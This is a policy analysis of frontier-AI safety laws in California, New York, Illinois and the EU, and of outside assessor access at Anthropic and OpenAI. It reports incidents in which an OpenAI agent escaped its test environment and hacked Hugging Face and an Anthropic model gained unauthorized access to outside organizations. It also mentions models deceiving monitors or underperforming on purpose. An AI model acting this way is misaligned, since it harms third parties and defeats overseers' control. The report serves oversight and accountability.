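Changes to a safety framework matter more now that some frameworks have legal force. In California, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty if it doesn't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's disclosure rules since August 2, 2026.

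Enforcement has only just begun. The Commission has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. California concluded that its law did not require a report when an OpenAI agent hacked another company.

### Four sets of rules

The table compares the main duties. The California entries follow the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and the New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's incident deadlines come from its Code of Practice, as Kodama and Chen describe them. A "large" developer is a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

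| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | same, for models that developers build, deploy or run in New York | same threshold as California | all developers of general-purpose models; safety duties start at 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | transparency report at release; safety framework (large developers) | same | same, plus a redacted audit report (large developers) | training-data summary |
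| What they send to officials | incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts (large developers) | same as New York | incident reports; technical documentation on request |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
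| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |

The three state laws share most of their wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk. That definition covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The EU code also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

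The three state laws in the table require large developers to publish information about safety but not about training data, which California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. In the EU, the only document that every developer of general-purpose models must publish is about training data. Even the state laws require smaller frontier developers to disclose very little about safety. Their transparency reports need only seven items, such as the developer's website, the release date and the supported languages, and none of the seven requires them to mention any danger.

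New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of that size.

Illinois's yearly audit begins in 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes, and so does the duty to publish a framework. But the transparency report has no separate starting date, so it seems to be due from January 2027. A large developer would then have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires a framework.

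### Penalties and deadlines

The EU can impose much larger fines than the states. Its maximum is 3% of turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A company with turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.5 billion. It would need well over a thousand separate violations in California to risk a similar sum.

All three states also limit their main penalties to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million still has to publish the basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but none of the three statutes sets a civil penalty for failing to do either. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and New York and Illinois specify that their laws give private citizens no right to sue.

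The deadlines differ in when they start as well as how long they last. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong signs on a Monday morning that a model has deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, then spend a week confirming it. The report would be due by Thursday morning in New York and Illinois. In California, the company could argue that the 15 days didn't start until the following Monday.

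The first report to a state gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Companies that signed the EU code have to follow up at least every four weeks until they resolve the problem. They then have 60 days to send a final report that analyses the cause, which would help a regulator much more than a brief notice.

The public will see little of this, because all three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. The states will instead publish anonymized, combined incident data. California is due to start in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. A reader might learn, for example, that developers reported three incidents in a year, but not which developers or models were involved.

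The penalty for breaking a safety framework also depends on the framework's wording. A court can check a promise to keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1% against test results, but a promise to reduce risk "appropriately" is much harder to break. The laws therefore give companies a reason to be vague. Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks vague even before California's law took effect.

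New York may be better placed than California to get specific disclosures. Its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. According to the amended text from the New York State Senate, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication requirements. The office could use that power to request numerical thresholds without new legislation.

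### The EU's first requests

In May 2026 the EU had a law on frontier models but still relied on developers to let officials examine the models. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model but had no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

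Since August 2, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028. Those delays apply to high-risk AI systems and did not change the date for general-purpose models.

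An investigation usually starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Commission can also restrict access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

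The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

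The second set may have had some effect. AI Accountability Lab's count of published summaries has roughly doubled since early August, though some of the companies would probably have published anyway. A regulator can easily spot a missing summary but will find it harder to enforce quality when a summary contains evasive answers.

It is also unclear how much pressure the requests put on companies. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, though the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. But Mondaq describes this rule only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models, so a model developer that ignored a simple request would be taking a risk.

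In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both developers had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

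Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, may be one obstacle because it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the OpenAI agent was running on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that the Act didn't yet apply. This would be a serious gap, because an agent that can break out of a test can do harm before its developer releases it.

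These requests are the only enforcement reported so far. Because the AI Office must keep the answers confidential, outsiders can't yet judge whether the companies cooperated or whether the office asked good questions.

### Why California did not count the hack

California officials concluded instead that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents" and defines them narrowly enough to make that conclusion plausible.

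An incident counts if a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, or if a developer's loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury. Tampering with or stealing a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A hack that damaged only computer systems would not meet any of these criteria unless the damage was enormous.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This provision comes closest to covering an agent that escapes from its testing environment. However, an agent could break into another company through an ordinary software flaw without deceiving its developer, and the provision would not apply.

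A high threshold for reporting spares the state from sorting through thousands of minor faults, but California's excludes some events that officials would surely want to know about. For example, if thieves copied all the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require a report until someone was hurt. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to report the theft within five days, which gives officials time to act before anyone misuses the model.

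Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted Wiener's original proposal, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. Legislators could cover incidents like this one without reviving all of SB 1047 by adding unauthorized access to outside computer systems to SB 53's list of incidents.

California has probably not yet brought a case under SB 53. The best available evidence is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), an assessment from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization. Its summary of the law's first year mentions no lawsuit or penalty, and it describes the state as still deciding which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. There could still have been a case, but the summary would probably have mentioned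 a penalty.

Singer and colleagues see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and officials check their claims. They call the law a critical first step, and also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research.

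California's rules did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, which counts against the law as a source of evidence. Some of the assessment's contributors have an interest in the outcome. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The assessment discloses these moves, and they don't all favour the same side.

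### Strong models below the threshold

Even a broader definition of an incident would not cover many of the models people use. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to particular models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used less. Those duties don't apply to a smaller model even when its developer counts as a frontier developer because of a larger one. The statute sets no end date for frontier developer status.

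The table shows what California requires when a large frontier developer releases a model below the threshold.

| Duty | Does it apply to the smaller model? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | no |
| Include the model in the safety framework | no |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | no |
| Report critical safety incidents | no, the law only encourages it |
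| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk from the model | probably not, because the law defines this risk through frontier models |
| Follow the framework and describe compliance truthfully | arguably, if the company chose to include the model |
| Protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | yes |
| Publish information about training data under AB 2013 | yes, if it is a generative model available to Californians |

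The protection for staff is broader because it comes from a separate part of SB 53, in the state's labor code. That part covers any "foundation model", whatever its size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. An employee whose job includes assessing serious risks could therefore warn the attorney general that a smaller model might help someone build a biological weapon, even though SB 53 would not require the company to tell anyone.

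California's law may leave another gap in how it counts computation, because it does not say whether a model's total includes the computation used to train another model that supplied its training data. For example, a company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use, and have it write training data for a second model, which takes only 5 × 10^25 operations and goes on sale.

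On the most natural reading, the company would have to send officials summaries of any risk assessments for the internal model but could release the second model without a transparency report. The EU's safety duties would cover the second model if the company sold it there, because its training used five times as much computing power as the EU's threshold. But a tenfold gain in efficiency would bring a model from California's threshold down to the EU's, so the EU could eventually have the same problem.

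Large developers publish system cards for many of their models anyway, so the immediate effect of the gap is on what they could legally stop publishing. Readers can't always tell whether a system card is compulsory, because developers rarely say how much computation a model took.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including the threshold. It has to consider whether people outside the company could verify which models the law covers. The department can only make recommendations, so legislators would have to change the threshold.

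Lowering the computation threshold would help for a while, but applying the duties to developers would probably work for longer. A frontier developer would have to report on its most capable models even if it had trained them with little computation. California already takes a similar approach in its protection for staff. The main objection is that a company might have to report on small, harmless models, but legislators could limit the duty to models that match or exceed the company's best earlier release on agreed tests. Developers would then have to publish those comparisons, which would also be more useful to the public than a figure for computation.

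### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried to discourage state laws of this kind. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order's stated aim is to avoid "50 discordant" state standards.

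An executive order can tell federal agencies what to do, but it can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down. The order evidently didn't deter New York or Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and approved an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July.

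The federal government has also used an older power, the subpoena, against the developers themselves. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

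The FTC is relying on its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't depend on how much computation a model took to train, so it could ask about a misleading safety claim for a model SB 53 doesn't cover. But an agency usually issues a subpoena after something has gone wrong, and gets only the information it thinks to request. Subpoenas also don't give the public a regular report to read before using a new model.

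The best argument for one national rule is that these models are sold nationwide and the worst accidents would affect more than one state. A developer with an incident in 2027 may have to notify three state governments on two timetables while still trying to contain the problem. Each state office also has to find people who understand the reports, and such experts are scarce and expensive. California and Illinois accept part of this argument within their own borders, since both laws stop cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

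So far, though, the state laws don't conflict much. California, New York and Illinois use the same computation and revenue thresholds and require frameworks to cover nearly the same subjects. A company can write one framework and one system card for all three. The extra work comes mainly from New York's and Illinois's registration statements, Illinois's audits and the different deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer could deal with the deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours. The laws could still diverge, especially if New York's office uses its power to add requirements.

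Supporters of state laws argue that without them there would, for now, be no law at all. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. He blamed politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Newsom had presented California's law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Two large states have now copied most of it, which gives Congress a tested text it could work from.

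The states have also prepared for a federal rule. California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard if that standard is about as strict as the state's or stricter. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if the standard also required independent audits. In all three states, a developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would violate state law, so the states would still have a role in enforcement.

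California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government. If a defence agency's contract required secrecy about a model, for instance, the developer might not have to publish the usual transparency report, and the public could know less about that model than about one built for office work.

The dispute therefore depends largely on what Congress would replace the state laws with. A national law as strict as Illinois's would save companies some paperwork and still give the public nearly all the same information. If Congress overrode the states without setting its own requirements, large developers could go back to deciding for themselves whether to publish a safety framework.

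## Who can check what developers say?

Laws can require a developer to publish a safety framework or a system card, but someone still has to check whether it is accurate. How much an outside assessor can check depends on what the developer lets it see. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors see much more than before, though both kept some control over what they could examine and publish.

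### Kinds of access

Anyone with an account can test a released model. This is enough to check claims about the product, such as whether it refuses the requests it should refuse under the developer's behaviour specification.

To check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, assessors need a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that groups testing for cyberattacks and biological risks used its models both with and without safeguards. Comparing the two versions also shows how well the safeguards work. OpenAI let several groups read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. This text can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

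Assessors need internal records and interviews with staff to check claims about the company itself, such as whether it ran the tests it promised or how it uses unreleased models. METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much internal records can add. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. When METR included the internal models, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times).

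An assessor who has a model's weights can retrain the model or study its internal workings. Retraining matters most for open-weight models, because attackers can retrain those too. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise. OpenAI changed the training process in response to their comments. The assessors could judge whether the method was sound, but they hadn't produced the results themselves.

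Assessors need the training data to check what a developer removed or rewarded. To find out whether training encouraged a model to deceive its monitors, for example, they have to see the tasks and rewards as well as the finished model. They may have one kind of access without another, so a phrase like "deep access" means little until the developer lists what it covers.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it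 wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

The outside evaluator METR has a six-person team at Anthropic with company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

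Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

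METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before, on more restrictive terms. For one review of a February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

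METR had much more data when it reviewed another section of the same August report, and it partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. An outsider could hardly have reached that view from public models alone.

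In METR's wider November study, Anthropic's redactions covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR can at least tell readers when a developer redacts such material.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 to give evaluators employee-like access as well. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research and METR, which test models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The table compares these agreements with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

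| Assessor | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks, incidents and whether the company follows its commitments | no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | no veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
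| METR at OpenAI | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | one training run | own report, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models and selected tests | own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | the inner workings of models during training | "deep access", without a published list | some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

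The biggest difference between the outside assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI is what they cover. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR can examine whether Anthropic keeps its promises, while none of OpenAI's four assessors has that job. Their reports probably won't show outsiders whether OpenAI followed its own framework after rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

The assessments could still reveal a lot about the models. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The team can see relevant code, datasets and rewards, and can question versions of a model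 saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest people. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and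 that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Apollo also has difficulty publishing what employees tell it, because it needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. For instance, if an engineer reports that the company skipped a test and no record of the decision is available, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI confirms it. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

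Transluce is under an even stricter limit when it studies OpenAI's internal-only models, because its agreement bars it from publishing results about them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to at least one such model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. This is a large omission, given how much developers rely on internal-only models.

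Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also objected that OpenAI treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, December 4, 2026). OpenAI has therefore not yet kept Altman's promise, but it still could, because it plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027 and has provisionally agreed to another one with METR.

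### Delay and payment

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. The principles it published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before a report comes out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but it makes much less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker. It could also keep a report from the public until after the model's release. In its own proposal to developers in October, METR asked for timely publication.

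Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security vulnerabilities differently from most problems with a model's behaviour. It defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that attackers could exploit and developers could feasibly fix, and Transluce warns the developer about these flaws before telling the public. Assessors and developers could use a similar distinction to decide which findings justify delaying public disclosure.

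OpenAI offered payment to all its outside assessors under its 2025 terms, either directly or as free use of its models, and said that payment never depended on the results. Some assessors declined. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses a lot of free access to their models. Refusing money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor that relies on free computing or model access would still have a financial reason to avoid conflict with a developer.

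### Compulsory audits

Developers agreed to all these arrangements voluntarily, although several had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits. A developer that dislikes the findings won't be able to cancel the next audit, as it could under a voluntary arrangement.

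On September 9, 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws dealing with AI auditors and independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. Once annual audits are compulsory for every large developer, some will be tempted to look for a lenient auditor. Standards for auditors' skills and conflicts of interest would make that harder.

Courts can also obtain evidence that an assessor would have to negotiate for. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. In a civil case, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began only after the incidents.

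### Researchers without an agreement

Many academics and journalists test models without a contract. They don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they usually have to accept its terms of service, which can forbid what a safety test involves. A researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, to see whether it refuses, may look just like someone who wants the weapon, and could lose their account.

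Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, since researchers who lose access can't finish their studies even if nobody sues them. It is hard to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, because criminals could claim to be one. The paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities help vet applicants, so that developers don't select all the people who evaluate them.

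Developers decide who can join their existing access programmes. OpenAI subsidises some assessors' use of its models, and Anthropic considers applications from cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to use a version of Claude with looser safeguards. Such programmes let vetted groups do work that the public version would block, but a developer can turn down a critic without giving a reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers.

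Even assessors with contracts have had more freedom to publish findings about released models. In OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, a model's outputs are confidential if the company hasn't released the model by the proposed publication date. Under one excerpt, researchers can include results from publicly available versions in non-commercial work without written approval. Researchers may therefore be able to report more bluntly with public access than with privileged access, although public access gives them less information.

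### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements came a few weeks after a dispute about what its staff could tell an assessor. After the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate in its offices for a total of six days. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was their main technical contact. In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

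According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* adds that the allegations included passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond this, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

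The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI explained its decision only verbally, citing "the way I communicated with METR" without saying what was wrong with it. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job, and suspected the real reason was months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying a leak of intellectual property and denied it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang wrote that staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

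OpenAI hasn't published what the three shared or which rule each broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for sharing secrets, even with a trustworthy recipient. But even if OpenAI was right about these three, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking to assessors, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can most easily protect themselves by saying less.

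Written rules about what staff may share would help, as would the private interviews METR asked developers to allow. OpenAI's terms for Apollo set clearer limits, but an employee outside the approved list can't raise a serious problem with Apollo's team without OpenAI hearing about it. This may especially discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward.

The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't list outside assessors such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who took the same concern to one would have to rely on other laws or on the company's permission.

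### Can assessors be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR "is not meaningfully independent", has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. Embedded evaluators also differ from the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them, because a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave.

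METR's finding about the early-warning threshold is some evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic in public. It isn't a very hard test, though, because Amodei was already calling for the whole industry to slow down, and a report that AI research was accelerating supported that case. A finding that Anthropic had concealed an incident would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face hack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents' outputs were often wrong or missing key details. A completely independent team given six days would have had the same trouble.

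Assessors have started to publish the terms they work under, which helps readers judge their reports. Transluce will disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A developer loses some credibility when its refusals are disclosed this way. Transluce will describe its terms using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Anthropic says evaluators also shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

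None of these measures stops a developer from choosing a sympathetic assessor or ending the arrangement. OpenAI chose four organisations, which makes it less likely that all of them will overlook the same problem, but it also set the scope and terms for each. A law could fix this by giving someone other than the developer a say in who does the assessment and guaranteeing assessors access to the records they need. Until then, assessors' reports are most convincing when they include findings the developer would have preferred to leave out.

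## What do open data, models and computing add?

Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI see only what the developer agrees to show them. Anyone can study a fully open model without permission, because its developer has published the weights, the training code, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. (Usage varies, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models open-source.) An open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi comes without its training data, so people who run or retrain it can't look up what it was trained on.

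### What researchers do with the data

Researchers can answer some questions only by searching the training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined whether a coding model's preference between faulty code and its corrected version depends on which was in its training data. Of the 50 best models on a coding benchmark, only two had open training data, and both were variants of StarCoder2.

A search of the training data can also show whether a model has already seen its test questions, which none of the companies in the 2025 transparency index reported. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi scanned the training data for its six fully open models and removed documents that overlapped with the 18 benchmarks it reports. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. The scan misses paraphrased or translated questions,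 but outsiders can run a better one on the data the team released.

Ai2, a US nonprofit research institute, offers OlmoTrace, a tool that links the behaviour of its Olmo models to specific training data, according to Data Phoenix. A match shows that a passage was in the training data but doesn't prove that it caused the model's answer.

Many fully open developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints per model to study the order in which skills emerge. The K2 Team compared its own checkpoints to explain a fault in its largest model. When a terminal stopped responding, the model often sent one interrupt command after another instead of waiting. This happened in 12.9% of attempts before post-training and in under 1% after a final round of training on examples. In those examples,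 the agent waited in 70% of the turns that followed unchanged output. It waited in none of the 446 comparable turns the team found in the earlier data. Someone with only the final weights could not have found this explanation.

### Removing dangerous biology

The most demanding use of open data is to remove part of it, train the model again and compare the results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether a model trained on little text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone later tried to teach it. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

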